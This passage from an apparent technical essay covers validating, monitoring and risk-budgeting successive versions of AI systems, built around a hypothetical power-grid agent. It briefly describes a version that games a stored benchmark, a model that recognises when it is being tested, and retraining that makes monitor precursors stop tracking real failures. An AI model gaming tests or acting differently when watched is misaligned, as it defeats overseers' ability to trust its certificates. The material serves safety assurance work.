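Without validation, the false-positive rate reached 9.8% for the drug analyst and 18.3% for the app analyst. With continual validation, it never exceeded 4.5% and 4.4%, respectively, in the test scenarios. For the app analyst, the rule that rewarded better detection was worse than no validation, with a false-positive rate of up to 81.7%, because the easiest way to find more true effects is to give more positive answers.

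Because rejecting every update would be an easy way to achieve safety, Sun and colleagues also measured *power*, the chance of recognizing a true effect. They compared it with the power of an ideal policy that used accurate estimates of each version's error rate and power. Continual validation achieved 82% of the ideal policy's power for the drug analyst and 96% for the app analyst. Choosing from a list tested in advance achieved only 52% and 80%, since it could not approve decision rules the AI invented along the way.

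Rejections sometimes led the AI to better updates. In one run, it proposed checking the app data every day, which raised the false-positive rate to 17%. After this update was rejected, the AI wrote a rule that allowed an early launch only on very strong evidence and adjusted the threshold on the last day. The final version had a false-positive rate of 4.3%. Of the 30 updates that failed validation for the app analyst, 28 really were above the limit, and the other two were just below it.

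The experiments are too small to check the 0.5% lifetime allowance. Twenty runs without a certificate error would be quite likely even if the true chance per run were several percent. The evidence for the allowance comes from the proof, and the experiments mainly show that the method can keep approving useful updates. The drug analyst also did slightly worse in scenarios outside the tests, where its rate exceeded 5% in up to 24 of 690 scenarios and reached at most 5.8%.

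### Tests that the developer has already used

The proof requires new test cases for every version. Sun and colleagues illustrate why with an extreme example, a version that looks up each case in a stored benchmark. If the case is there, it copies the answer of a reference version that passes the benchmark. Otherwise, it reports a positive result. This version gets exactly the same benchmark score as the reference version, but its false-positive rate is 100% on new data with continuous measurements, which will practically never match a stored case. A grid agent built this way could handle a million stored test situations perfectly and open the wrong switch in every other situation.

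Nobody would build such a version on purpose, but repeated tuning has a similar, milder effect. Suppose a developer tries many thresholds on the same stored cases and keeps the most permissive one that still passes. Its result is probably partly luck, so its true error rate may be above the limit. This can happen even if the developer sees only the scores and not the cases.

Reusing a benchmark does not always cause trouble. The fixed benchmark let through bad versions of the drug analyst because their faults lay in scenarios it did not include. For the app analyst, all six updates that would have exceeded 5% did so in scenarios that the benchmark happened to include, and the fixed benchmark kept 98% of the ideal power, slightly more than continual validation. But a developer cannot know in advance which case applies.

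If the validator tests every version on new cases, it can publish all the old ones, because the next round will not use them. But someone must be able to generate as many realistic cases as the tests require, which is much easier for a shopping app than for a continent's weather.

### Failures just outside the tests

A more general objection applies to any finite amount of testing. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, numbers all possible inputs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and considers a system that modifies itself while its tests become more thorough. At stage t, the tests cover inputs 0 to t, and the system behaves correctly on all of these and wrongly on every larger input. At the next stage, the tests cover one more input, and the system has learned to handle exactly that one, so it passes every test at every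 stage while still failing on all the untested inputs.

Gumbau Mezquita extends this to every procedure that checks a finite, predetermined set of inputs and approves any system that handles them all correctly. For each such procedure, there is a series of versions that are all unsafe and all approved. A perfect test record at every stage therefore doesn't guarantee that any version is safe, though the paper acknowledges that such a series is unlikely to arise by accident.

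The construction works only if the system's designer knows the tests in advance, an assumption the proof uses explicitly. Choosing random tests after the freeze prevents the designer from knowing them. If a version fails on a share ε of the demands it will meet, it passes K independent random tests with probability (1 − ε)^K. For ε = 1% and K = 580, that probability is 0.3%. A system that behaves well only inside a small tested region would almost certainly fail at least one of these tests.

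Sun and colleagues also randomize the scenarios themselves, because a version can exploit a known list of them. Their fixed drug scenarios used studies with 24, 36 or 48 volunteers, so a version could follow the reference analysis at those sizes and accept every drug in a study of any other size. They therefore add random scenarios, starting with 580 for the first update and rising to 1,962 for the thousandth. With a further allowance of 0.5%, every approved version is then within the error limit on at least 99% of the scenario distribution. In the experiment, the random scenarios led to the rejection of twelve updates that raised the error rate at other study sizes, while the share of ideal power fell only from 82% to 79%.

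Random tests therefore resolve the objection for a risk budget, which permits a small failure probability. They do not guarantee correct behavior on every possible input, as Gumbau Mezquita asks. A failure that affects one demand in a billion will almost always escape a few thousand random tests, and even that failure rate is too high for a catastrophe.

Random tests also cover only the distribution they are drawn from. Sun and colleagues prove that a version with a low error rate in every old scenario can still have an error rate that approaches 100% as a factor those scenarios never varied increases. They therefore add scenarios whenever a version starts to use a new kind of information. If the grid agent gets a new weather feed, the tests should include late, missing and wrong forecasts.

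Finally, Sun and colleagues assume that a version cannot tell a test from real use. A model that suspects it is being tested, as a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 often did, may violate this assumption. The cases that look like tests then form a known region, like the one in Gumbau Mezquita's example, even if the validator chooses cases within it at random.

### Small losses that add up

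Even perfect tests would not prevent a gradual decline in reliability if the approval rule allows one. Suppose the rule allows each update of the grid agent to have a failure probability up to 10% higher than the previous version's. After 20 updates, or about a year and a half, the failure probability could be 1.1^20 ≈ 6.7 times its original value without a single certificate error.

Companies can get a new drug approved by showing that it is not much worse than an existing one. If each new drug is compared only with the latest, quality can gradually fall, a problem medical statisticians call *bio-creep*. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) examines whether the same could happen to diagnostic software, which companies can change far more easily than drugs.

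They simulated software that classifies patients as sick or healthy, and measured the share of each group it classified correctly. An update was acceptable if neither share fell by more than five percentage points and at least one rose. In their first simulation, each proposed model lowered one share by 2.5 points and raised the other by 1.25, and the share that fell alternated from one update to the next. Each update could therefore look like a reasonable trade, but every two updates lowered both shares by 1.25 points.

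The table shows the share of healthy patients that the software classified correctly. The results for sick patients were nearly the same.

| What a new version is compared with | Final share, steady decline | Final share, quality rises and falls | Average share, rapid improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No updates allowed | 79% | 70% | 68% |
| Latest approved version | 72% | 80% | 77% |
| Original version | 78% | 75% | 78% |
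| Every approved version | 78% | 80% | 75% |
| Nothing (all updates approved) | no better than guessing | 71% | 79% |

Comparing each proposed update with the latest version allowed a loss of about seven points over roughly nine approved updates. Comparing it with the original version prevented this, but did badly in the simulation where the proposed models first improved and then alternately got worse and better. A fixed reference protects only the original level of performance, so once the software was much better than that, almost any decline was still acceptable, and the policy approved 42 updates on average.

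Requiring a new version to be acceptable compared with *every* approved version avoided both problems but delayed improvements. When each proposed model was four points better than the current one, this strict policy reached the same level as the others but took longer, so patients had worse software in the meantime.

The strict policy also failed when the ranking of the models kept changing. The researchers simulated models whose quality rose and fell in waves, so a worse model sometimes looked better for a while. The policy ended at 63%, compared with 77% for keeping the first model. A grid agent update that does better in a summer comparison could mislead its developer in the same way.

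Feng and colleagues' strict policy limits the expected number of bad approvals within a moving window of 15 rounds, not over the software's lifetime. Old tests stop counting when they leave the window. With an unlimited window, they explain, the policy would keep using up its allowance without regaining any, and would soon approve hardly anything. In practice, their policies would have to rely on data from new patients, which arrive slowly; several of their simulations assumed only a few hundred per round. Sun and colleagues can allow an unlimited series because they simulate as much data as each test needs. Where that is impossible, Feng and colleagues suggest that experts could review the software thoroughly every couple of years, with automatic approvals in between.

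For a risk budget, the simplest protection is an absolute bound that every version must meet. Losses then cannot add up to more than the bound allows. A relative comparison is also impractical for rare failures. If the developer tests two equally good versions separately, showing that the new one is at most 10% worse requires about 1,400 failures of each (for 95% confidence and an 80% chance that the test succeeds). At a failure probability of 10^-9, that means more than a trillion trials per version. Relative rules are therefore useful mainly for frequent, minor errors.

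A fixed reference version can still save work. Sun and colleagues run the new version and the reference version on the same simulated data and count only the cases in which their decisions differ. If an update never adds a positive result, this reduces the required number of datasets from 28,008 to 1,414 in one example. Because the reference stays the same, small differences cannot accumulate from one version to the next.

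### From certificates to lifetime risk

The lifetime theorem limits the chance that a bad version ever passes, but not the total number of failures, because good versions fail too. If the drug analyst assesses 1,000 drugs that are not equivalent, it may wrongly accept about 45 of them even if every certificate is correct, and that number grows with use. That may be tolerable for a statistical test, but a budget for blackouts has to count the failures of good versions as well.

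Let b_v be the certified bound on the failure probability of version v, n_v the number of steps it runs, and δ_v its allowance for a certificate error. Then

lifetime risk ≤ (n_1 b_1 + n_2 b_2 + ⋯) + (δ_1 + δ_2 + ⋯)

This holds because either some bad version passed, which has probability at most the right-hand sum, or every version in service is within its bound. In the second case, the ledger applies with b_v in place of p_v, so the risk is at most the left-hand sum. The left-hand sum includes only versions that enter service, while the right-hand sum includes every attempt. The operator can choose n_v and b_v along the way, as long as the totals stay within limits set in advance.

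Suppose the grid agent's developer reserves 0.6% of the 1% budget for operation and 0.4% for certificate errors, and requires b = 10^-9 for every version. The 0.6% then allows 0.006/10^-9, or 6 million, steps in total. One copy would take 57 years to run them, and ten copies would take just under six years.

Now consider the tests. A version with a failure probability above b gets through m trials without a failure with probability less than (1 − b)^m, or about e^(−bm). To reduce this to δ_r, the developer needs

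m = ln(1/δ_r) / b

trials without a failure. The table gives the result, in billions of trials, for three ways to divide the 0.4%.

| Update | Shares fall as 1/r² | Shares halve each time | 1,000 equal shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 6.0 | 6.2 | 12.4 |
| 10th | 10.6 | 12.5 | 12.4 |
| 100th | 15.2 | 75 | 12.4 |
| 1,000th | 19.8 | 699 | 12.4 |

Halving the share at each update requires a very large number of trials after a few dozen updates. Equal shares require fewer trials than the 1/r² schedule in the long run, but leave nothing for update 1,001. Dividing the budget differently between operation and errors helps only a little. With 0.9% for operation and 0.1% for errors, the first update would need 4.9 billion trials to license the same 6 million steps.

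The first test is thus about a thousand times as long as the entire service it helps to license. This ratio does not depend on b, because a less strict bound shortens the test and reduces the number of permitted steps by the same factor. A larger budget would lower the ratio, to about 62 if society accepted a 10% lifetime risk divided in the same proportions.

On a real grid, 6 billion trials at one every five minutes would take 57,000 years. To finish them in a simulator within the four weeks between updates, the developer would need to run about 2,500 trials per second. If the agent needs ten seconds for each decision, that requires 25,000 copies running in parallel, and the tenth update would require about 44,000.

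Many good versions would fail such a test. A version with a failure probability of 10^-10, ten times lower than required, has a 55% chance of passing 6 billion trials without a failure. Extending the test to 8.2 billion trials and allowing one failure gives the same protection and raises that chance to 80%.

The combined bound is conservative because it assumes that every bad version that passes will cause a blackout. A version whose failure rate is only slightly too high will probably do no harm in its 8,000 steps, and a very dangerous one will probably not pass. If a version has probability p of failing on each trial or step, the chance that it passes m trials without a failure and then fails within n steps of service is at most about np × e^(−mp). This is highest when p = 1/m, where it equals n/(em), or about 0.37 n/m. Summed over 6 million steps, the risk stays within the whole 1% budget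 if the developer runs about 220 million trials per update.

That is 27 times fewer than 6 billion but still 37 times the length of the entire service, and the developer has to repeat it for every update. The calculation also reduces the budget for each rejected version as if its steps had been run, so a developer who submits many bad versions uses up the budget without running any of them. It also does not certify a particular failure rate, which a regulator may want to know.

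For rare catastrophes, then, testing each version from scratch is feasible only in simulation, and the certificates are only as reliable as the simulator. The allowances δ_r cover only bad luck in the choice of test cases. If the simulator leaves out ice storms, for example, every certificate in the series could be wrong at once. Nobody can check by observation that a simulator reproduces events that occur once in a billion steps, so the risk from simulator error may well be larger than the 0.4% set aside for bad luck.

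A developer can reduce the number of trials needed by testing the agent and its interlock separately. The earlier rates, 10^-4 for dangerous attempts and 10^-5 for attempts that get past the interlock, multiply to the required 10^-9. At the first update, with δ_1 split equally between the two claims, this takes about 67,000 clean trials of the agent and 670,000 of the interlock. But the interlock tests have to include the kinds of attempts that the new version makes, and the product underestimates the combined failure rate if the agent and the interlock tend to fail in the same unusual situations.

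Prior evidence can shorten the tests further, to the extent that it still applies after the change. The developer can also update less often, or restrict the possible decisions to a set of paths certified in advance, so that some updates need no new certificate.

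## Monitoring for a higher failure rate between certifications

A certificate describes one version under the conditions of its tests. If the weather, the users or the serving software change a week later, the failure probability can rise while the certificate stays valid on paper. Until someone stops or repairs the system, every step adds extra risk. If p rises from p_0 to p_1, then

extra risk ≈ (p_1 − p_0) × (steps before the alarm + steps from the alarm to the repair)

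Suppose the grid agent's p rises from 10^-8 to 10^-7. One copy running for four weeks at the higher rate adds about 0.07% to the lifetime risk, while ten copies running for a year add about 9%, which is nine times the whole budget. A budget therefore has to allow for the time it takes to notice a rise.

### A test that the operator can check at any time

The operator could compare the recent failure rate with the certified one every day, but repeated checking weakens the error-rate guarantee of an ordinary statistical test, as in Lanotte's simulations. Dividing the allowed error rate among the checks with a spending schedule restores the guarantee. Podkopaev and Ramdas found in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) that this makes the test less sensitive than one designed for continuous checking.

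A test of that kind works like a bet against the claim that p is still at most p_0. The operator starts with a score of 1 and, after each step, multiplies it by

- p_1/p_0 if the step was a failure;
- (1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0) if it was not.

The score is a running likelihood ratio. It gives how many times more probable the record is if p equals p_1 than if p equals p_0. If p is in fact p_0, the average factor is

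p_0 × p_1/p_0 + (1 − p_0) × (1 − p_1)/(1 − p_0) = p_1 + (1 − p_1) = 1

If p equals p_0, the score is a martingale, so its average stays at 1. If p is below p_0, the score shrinks on average. The operator raises an alarm when the score reaches 1/α.

Ville's inequality, from 1939, guarantees that the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm is at most α. To see why, suppose the operator freezes the score when it reaches 1/α. Its average over all possible histories is still at most 1. If a share A of the histories contain an alarm, they alone contribute at least A/α to that average, so A is at most α. The operator can therefore check after every step for as long as the system runs.

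The guarantee requires p to be at most p_0 at every step, given everything that has happened so far, not just on average. Pan and colleagues analyzed 479 occasions on which self-driving test cars in California left autonomous mode. The monthly counts had about twice the variance expected under a simple model of independent events for Waymo, and about three times for Pony AI. If the grid agent's errors cluster in the same way, one bad storm could set off a false alarm in a normal year. The operator can reduce this problem by using a higher p_0 for steps during storms.

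### How many failures an alarm takes

Suppose the operator wants to detect a tenfold rise with α = 0.001, so the alarm threshold is 1,000. Each failure multiplies the score by ten, and each step without a failure reduces it slightly. Three failures in quick succession leave the score just short of 1,000, so an alarm requires at least four failures.

We can estimate the average from the logarithm of the score, which grows by about ln 10 − 0.9, or 1.4, for each expected failure after the rise. The logarithm has to reach ln 1,000, or 6.9, which takes about five failures (6.9/1.4 ≈ 4.9). The exact average is higher, at 5.6, because the last failure usually pushes the score well past the threshold.

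This test is useless if the failures are blackouts, because the operator would stop the agent after the first one, and the budget is meant to prevent even that one. Tolerating more false alarms hardly helps, since the test still needs 2.8 failures on average at α = 5%.

The operator can instead count a *precursor*, a minor event whose rate is believed to rise and fall with the rate of blackouts. Suppose the interlock blocks an unsafe instruction 1,000 times as often as a blackout occurs, and both rates rise tenfold together. The alarm still comes after 5.6 events on average, but the events are now blocked instructions instead of blackouts. The expected number of blackouts by then is 0.0056, a little over half of the 1% budget.

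The table extends the example to other rises, with a normal precursor rate of 10^-5 per step and a test designed for each size of rise.

| Rise in both rates | Precursors before the alarm | Steps before the alarm | Extra blackouts expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twofold | 37 | 1.9 million | 0.019 |
| Tenfold | 5.6 | 56,000 | 0.005 |
| Hundredfold | 2.4 | 2,400 | 0.002 |

Small rises in the failure rate can do more damage than large ones because they take much longer to detect. If the rate doubled, the agent would typically finish its planned million steps before the alarm went off. Shekhar and Ramdas (2023), in *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences*, likewise find that the expected detection delay depends inversely on the size of the increase in average loss.

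A test designed for the wrong size of rise may fail to detect it. For example, the score of the tenfold test tends to fall if the true rise is less than about fourfold. To cover several sizes of rise, the operator can divide the initial stake among tests designed for each and monitor their total score, which is also a martingale.

Even a tenfold rise takes 56,000 steps to detect. Ten copies would run that many steps in 19 days, but one copy would need more than six months, by which time the developer would have replaced the version about six times. A more frequent precursor shortens the delay. If the precursor normally occurs at 1% of steps, a million times as often as a blackout, the alarm detects a tenfold rise in about 55 steps, which takes one copy less than five hours.

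These figures assume that the score is 1 when the rise begins. After a normal year, the score would typically have fallen to around a thousandth, and the alarm would take about twice as many precursors. To limit this delay, the operator can restart the test at every update, using a spending schedule to divide α among the restarts. For rises that begin between updates, the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure adds up the scores of tests started at every past step. Its guarantee is weaker: the average number of steps before a false alarm is at least the threshold. For the grid agent, a threshold of 1,000 guarantees an average of only three and a half days before a false alarm, and guaranteeing an average of one year requires a threshold of 105,000.

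Monitoring can still make the budget last much longer. In the earlier example, 2% of updates produced a dangerous version with p = 10^-5, and the budget lasted for six versions. A dangerous version would produce the precursor about once in 100 steps. A test designed for a thousandfold rise would usually raise the alarm at the second precursor, after about 200 steps or 17 hours. The chance of a blackout before the alarm is 0.2%, compared with 7.7% over the version's full four weeks. If the operator returned to a good version as soon as the alarm was raised, the budget would last for about 83 versions.

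### When the precursor no longer tracks the failure

All of this depends on the two rates rising together. Counting blocked instructions helps estimate a_i, the chance of a dangerous attempt, but gives almost no information about h_i, the chance that an attempt causes a serious failure. When the developer let the grid agent override the interlock, a test based on attempts would have moved further from an alarm even though the risk had risen.

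Retraining can also change the ratio of blocked instructions to blackouts. Blocked instructions are obvious training material, and a developer who uses them may produce a version that avoids the mistakes the interlock catches but still makes the ones it misses. Blocked instructions then become rarer, but blackouts do not. After such an update, nobody knows whether the ratio is still 1,000 to 1, and blackouts are too rare for anyone to measure it again.

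Industrial safety provides some evidence that the rates of frequent and rare accidents can change independently. The Baker report on the oil company BP, discussed in Hopkins's *Thinking about process safety* (2009), warned companies not to use indicators of personal safety to measure process safety, the prevention of events such as explosions and major leaks. A refinery where few workers slip and fall may still be close to an explosion. Safety+Health's *Use the right metrics for SIF prevention* cites a RAND study in which US states with low rates of nonfatal injury often had high fatality rates. The magazine's explanation is that better reporting often goes with a stronger safety culture. A low count may therefore mean that people report less. If the grid agent's precursor is a human operator overriding an instruction, the count will also fall when operators stop paying attention.

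The best precursors are probably events that differ from the serious failure only by luck, such as a wrong instruction that was harmless because the lines happened to have spare capacity. The operator can also measure h_i directly by regularly sending the interlock unsafe test instructions. The operator would then see a rise in either factor, provided the test instructions resemble the agent's real mistakes.

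### Shifts in inputs and shifts in harm

Researchers have applied tests of this kind to machine learning models, but so far only to detect changes in frequent errors. Podkopaev and Ramdas calculate an upper limit on a model's average loss before deployment and a lower limit on its average loss since. They raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit by more than a chosen tolerance. The lower limit is valid at all times simultaneously, so the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a set level, even if conditions keep changing.

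They tried this on a network that recognizes handwritten digits, with a tolerance of ten percentage points. Of the distortions they applied, only moving the digit within the image did consistent harm, although it looks the mildest to a person. In another experiment using photographs, only the thickest of three levels of artificial fog did consistent harm. They argue that an alarm should depend on harm, since many changes in the inputs leave performance intact.

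To measure harm, someone has to find the right answers for at least some cases. In *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026) reduce this work by having a second model label most of the data and using a few true labels to correct its bias. They monitored a small language model that answered 16 questions per round, only one of which had a checked answer. From round 200 they gave it harder questions. Its average error since the start passed the limit at round 280, and the alarm came at about round 500, compared with 530 for the older method. By then the model had answered about 4,800 questions since the change. That delay is long given that the experiments generally allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. Part of it arises because the 200 rounds before the change hold down the average, and restarting the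 average at the change would avoid this.

Monitoring the inputs is easier. It tracks the shares w_i of each type of demand in the formula for p, but not the failure probabilities q_i. If the developer moves the grid agent to a stormier region, the operator can work out the new shares from weather records alone and, if the q_i are known, recalculate p before anything has failed. But if retraining raises the q_i, the inputs don't change, so an input monitor can't detect the increase.

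*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of monitoring. Its example is a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A shift toward younger patients changes the inputs but makes prediction easier, while a shift toward patients much older than those in the training data may make prediction fail. If a new microbe is especially severe in children, the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

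The method scores how unusual each new case is, for example by the gap between prediction and outcome, and ranks it among earlier cases. If nothing has changed, every rank is equally likely, so betting on the ranks has no expected profit. Multiplying the stake by c is therefore evidence of a change, and by Ville's inequality the probability of this ever happening without one is at most 1/c. When the mix of inputs shifts mildly, the method reweights the earlier cases to match, which avoids an unnecessary alarm. A second bet, run in parallel, uses only the inputs. If both bets succeed, the inputs have probably shifted too far for reweighting. If only the main bet succeeds, the relationship between inputs and outcomes has probably changed.

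On three datasets about medical spending, bicycle rentals and superconductors, this method detected harmful changes introduced artificially after 116 to 190 cases on average. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test needed 537 to 803 with the same 1% limit on false alarms. But the faster method responds to any change in the ranks, while the slower one establishes that the average loss has gone up.

Prinster and colleagues also had to correct their general theorem, which holds only if new data do not depend on the *order* of earlier data. The first four versions of the paper omitted this assumption. The correction does not affect their experiments, but an attacker who adapts to a system's latest reply could violate the assumption.

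### Safety cases that change with the evidence

An alarm is useful only if it leads to a decision. UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as self-driving cars, therefore requires *safety performance indicators*. *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues, 2024) explains that each indicator compares a measurement with a threshold and is tied to a particular claim in the safety case. For the grid agent, the claim might be that the interlock stops all but one in 100,000 unsafe instructions. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim no longer holds, and the engineers must find the cause and respond, for example by repairing the software, restricting where the system operates or taking the fleet out of service.

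The standard requires leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a fail-safe, as well as any lagging ones, such as accidents. After a software update, developers must consider whether the indicators need to change. They must also record which configuration each measurement came from.

Ratiu and colleagues point out that a breached indicator refutes its claim, but a claim can be false even when its indicator has not been breached. A large safety case also contains more claims than anyone can monitor, and the response to a breach may come too late. They propose "meta-indicators" that register when a loss occurs without any earlier warning from lower-level indicators. A meta-indicator for blackouts would therefore register only after the event the budget is meant to prevent.

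Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, show how indicators could feed into a risk estimate. Their example is an aircraft that uses a neural network to taxi itself along the runway's center line. Several barriers keep the aircraft from running off the side, including one that switches the network off when the aircraft strays and another that brakes. In their invented figures, the first barrier works in 24 of 32 flight tests. The operator then relaxes it to move aircraft along faster, and it fails in four of ten taxi runs. Updating the estimates with these failures multiplies the estimated risk of leaving the runway by 1.49. When the operator relaxes the braking barrier as well, the estimated risk rises to 15 times its original value, although no aircraft has left the runway.

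The calculation works because barriers are used far more often than accidents happen. As Denney and Pai emphasize, the definition of a barrier failure must also stay the same after the operator relaxes the barrier. Otherwise, events that used to count as failures would count as successes under the looser limit.

Denney and Pai's threshold for the first barrier, which allows two failures in ten runs, shows why indicators need proper statistics. A barrier that works 75% of the time, the rate seen in the flight tests, would exceed this threshold in 47% of sets of ten runs. An operator who checked every set would soon get used to ignoring the alarm. Denney and Pai have built part of the method into a prototype tool, which calculates indicators from live data but does not yet account for the indicators' uncertainty in the final risk.

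*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a "continuous-evolution pattern" for AI systems in general. Its main claim is that a system remains acceptably safe after a given update. The support for this claim is a controlled update process with rollback, a comparison with the previous version, and indicators that stay within limits set in advance. The paper's case study, a system that helps a government evaluate tenders, uses a different pattern, so this one is still only a proposal.

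Its weak point is the comparison, which requires that a new version show no statistically significant decline from the previous one. A small enough test will almost never find such a decline. Comparing each version only with the last also allows bio-creep, in which small declines add up over successive versions. An absolute limit on each indicator would prevent this.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that developers of the most advanced models have more left to do. Work on safety cases for these models concentrates on the decision to deploy, they argue, whereas engineers in other industries maintain a safety case from the start of development until the system is retired. They write that an aircraft is safe to fly because of decisions made throughout its development, not merely because it did not crash in tests.

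When an indicator triggers a review of a claim, the operator should correct the ledger as well as repair the system. If the grid agent ran 56,000 steps at a failure rate of 10^-7 per step before the alarm, those steps used 0.56% of risk instead of the 0.056% originally entered, and repairing the agent does not restore the difference to the budget.

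## Whether an update may reset the budget

After an alarm, the grid agent's developer will usually replace the faulty version. The developer may then argue that the ledger should restart from zero, because the version that used up the allowance no longer runs. With an update every four weeks, whether updates reset the ledger matters more than the size of the budget, because a 1% limit is strict if it covers the whole service but hardly limits the total risk if each version gets a new 1%.

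### Three meanings of "reset"

The word covers three separate decisions:

- An *evidence reset* means ignoring the old version's record when estimating the new version's failure probability.
- A *budget reset* means giving the new version a full risk allowance, whatever earlier versions have used.
- A *reference reset* means judging later versions against the new version instead of an older one.

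Suppose the agent's versions have used 0.6 percentage points of the 1% budget when the developer replaces the model with one trained from scratch. An evidence reset may be right, because the old model's clean record is weak evidence about the new one. But replacing the model does not undo the 0.6% risk the region has already run. With a budget reset, the new version could use 1% instead of the remaining 0.4%, and the total risk would rise to about 1.6%.

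Losing the old version's record is, if anything, a reason for more caution, so it would be strange to give the new version a larger risk budget than the old one had left.

A reference reset brings the risk of bio-creep, unless every version must also meet an absolute limit.

### The argument from survival

The case for a budget reset has four premises:

1. The old version no longer runs.
2. It never caused a serious failure.
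3. The risk it posed is therefore gone.
4. A decision should depend only on future risk.

The developer concludes that the new version may have a full 1%.

Premise 1 is often only partly true. Some regions may update late, and the operator may go back to the old version if the new one has problems. The old version's actions can also cause harm after it has been replaced. If the agent sets a protective relay wrongly in May, the mistake may cause a blackout in December, several updates later.

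Premise 2 is easy to check for blackouts but not for hidden harms. An agent may have leaked the grid's access codes without anyone noticing.

If both are true, premise 3 is true as well. Once a period has passed without a blackout, the probability that there was one in that period is zero. Survival is also evidence about the future. Bishop and colleagues' confidence horizon illustrates this, again with 92% prior confidence that the system has no dangerous fault. If the system never changes, a regulator can keep extending its permission without the total risk ever exceeding 8%, because every extension depends on the same 8% doubt. But if each of 13 yearly versions brought its own independent 8% doubt, the chance that at least one had a dangerous fault would be 66%. A clean record supports trust in the system that produced it, so replacing that system is a poor reason to reset the budget.

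An agent regains very little of its risk budget by avoiding a blackout so far. Suppose its chance of completing its whole service without a blackout, as judged from the start, must stay at 99%, and it has already run a 0.6% risk. It must then complete the rest without a blackout with probability 0.99/0.994, which allows a further risk of 0.4024%. This is 0.0024 percentage points more than the 0.4% left by subtraction, because later versions run only in the 99.4% of cases without an earlier blackout.

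Premise 4 is reasonable, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Even if only future risk matters, the premises don't imply that 1% is the right amount for the rest of the service, because the regulator chose 1% for the entire service. The same reasoning would also apply without an update. After any day without a failure, that day's risk is in the past, so the budget should reset every night, which would leave the total risk without a limit.

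A policy of granting a new 1% risk budget at every release accepts a total risk of 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, over 100 releases, as judged before the first one. The grid agent would reach its hundredth release in less than eight years. To keep the total risk over 100 releases within 1%, the regulator could allow only about 0.01% per release.

### Planning once and replanning after each success

Suppose a regulator refuses any plan with a risk above 1%. Before the service begins, someone asks whether a second version may use another 1% if the first one survives. The regulator says no, because the total risk would be 1.99%. Asked again after the first version has survived, the regulator says yes, because only 1% lies ahead. These answers conflict, because the only new information is that the first version survived, which the original question already assumed.

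Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. Lotito's *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice* describes three ways of dealing with it, using the economist Peter Hammond's example of a person tempted to try an addictive drug. The person would most like to take the drug for a while and then stop, and would rather never take it than become addicted. Once addicted, though, they will not want to stop. Similarly, a regulator might prefer one release to none, and none to a hundred, but want another release after every success.

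- A *myopic* regulator approves each release in turn and ends up with a hundred.
- A *sophisticated* regulator foresees this and refuses the first release.
- A *resolute* regulator approves one release and then stops, despite wanting to go on.

A lifetime budget needs a regulator that will refuse to reset it, or a law that prevents resets. If the public expects resets, it has good reason to oppose a first release that it would otherwise accept.

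Lotito explains that this conflict arises under risk when preferences are not linear in probability. People who maximize expected utility never face it, because they weigh each outcome by its probability. Past risk doesn't affect their choices, so they choose the same way before and after it. A hard cap of 1% is not linear, because it permits a risk of 0.99% and forbids one of 1.01%, whatever the benefits.

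This is the best case for replanning. Suppose each release provides four weeks of service worth $20 million and carries a 1% risk of a blackout that would cost $1 billion. The expected cost of each release is then $10 million, so even the hundredth is worthwhile, although 100 releases over nearly eight years carry a 63% chance of a blackout. Refusing a release because earlier ones succeeded would forgo an expected net gain of $10 million. Carrying past risk forward can also look arbitrary. If two neighboring regions have identical grids and agents, they face the same future risk, but the one with the longer history would have to stop first.

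The best case for planning once is that societies often set a cap because they cannot or will not put a price on the harm. The people who decide on each release may also profit from it, so they will find a reason to approve the next one. Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, answers the charge that past risk is irrelevant. According to the summary in *Nash Equilibrium with Non-Expected Utility*, Machina argues that later preferences should account for the risk already borne, so that later choices match earlier ones. On this view, the region accepted a single gamble with a 1% chance of loss, and the risk it has already borne without loss is still part of that gamble.

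The difference between the two neighboring regions also looks less arbitrary when we consider many regions. If 1,000 independent regions follow a lifetime cap of 1%, at most about ten will have a blackout. If they allow a new 1% risk at each of 100 releases, about 634 will.

Replanning is therefore defensible for someone who has decided how much benefit would outweigh a failure, but that person has no use for a lifetime budget. The same reasoning does not justify promising the public a lifetime limit of 1% and then resetting it.

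### Replanning without breaking the limit

A regulator can keep a lifetime limit and still change plans. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic Consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control Problems*, study planners who make decisions in stages, such as managers of a stock of goods. A planner who knows the current state of the system can usually replan at each stage without contradicting the original plan. Adding a limit on a probability breaks this consistency, because the planner then needs information beyond the current stock. Keeping track of that information restores consistency. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (2022) shows that one extra running total is enough for a related class of problems. For the grid agent, the ledger balance can serve as this total.

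Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, give a rule for replanning during a mission of fixed length and show why imposing the original limit again halfway through is a mistake. A plan may begin with a 99% chance of completing the mission safely. If a storm then damages several lines, the chance for the rest of the mission may fall to 97%, and a new requirement of 99% might be impossible to meet. After a lucky stretch, the chance may rise to 99.9%, and the same requirement would let the operator take more risk than planned.

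Instead, they compare each new plan with the one it replaces, starting from the present state:

new plan's chance of safety ≥ γ × old plan's chance of safety

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that can differ from one change to the next. If the first plan has a chance S_0 of completing the mission safely, the whole sequence of plans has a chance of at least

S_0 × γ_1 × γ_2 × γ_3 × ⋯

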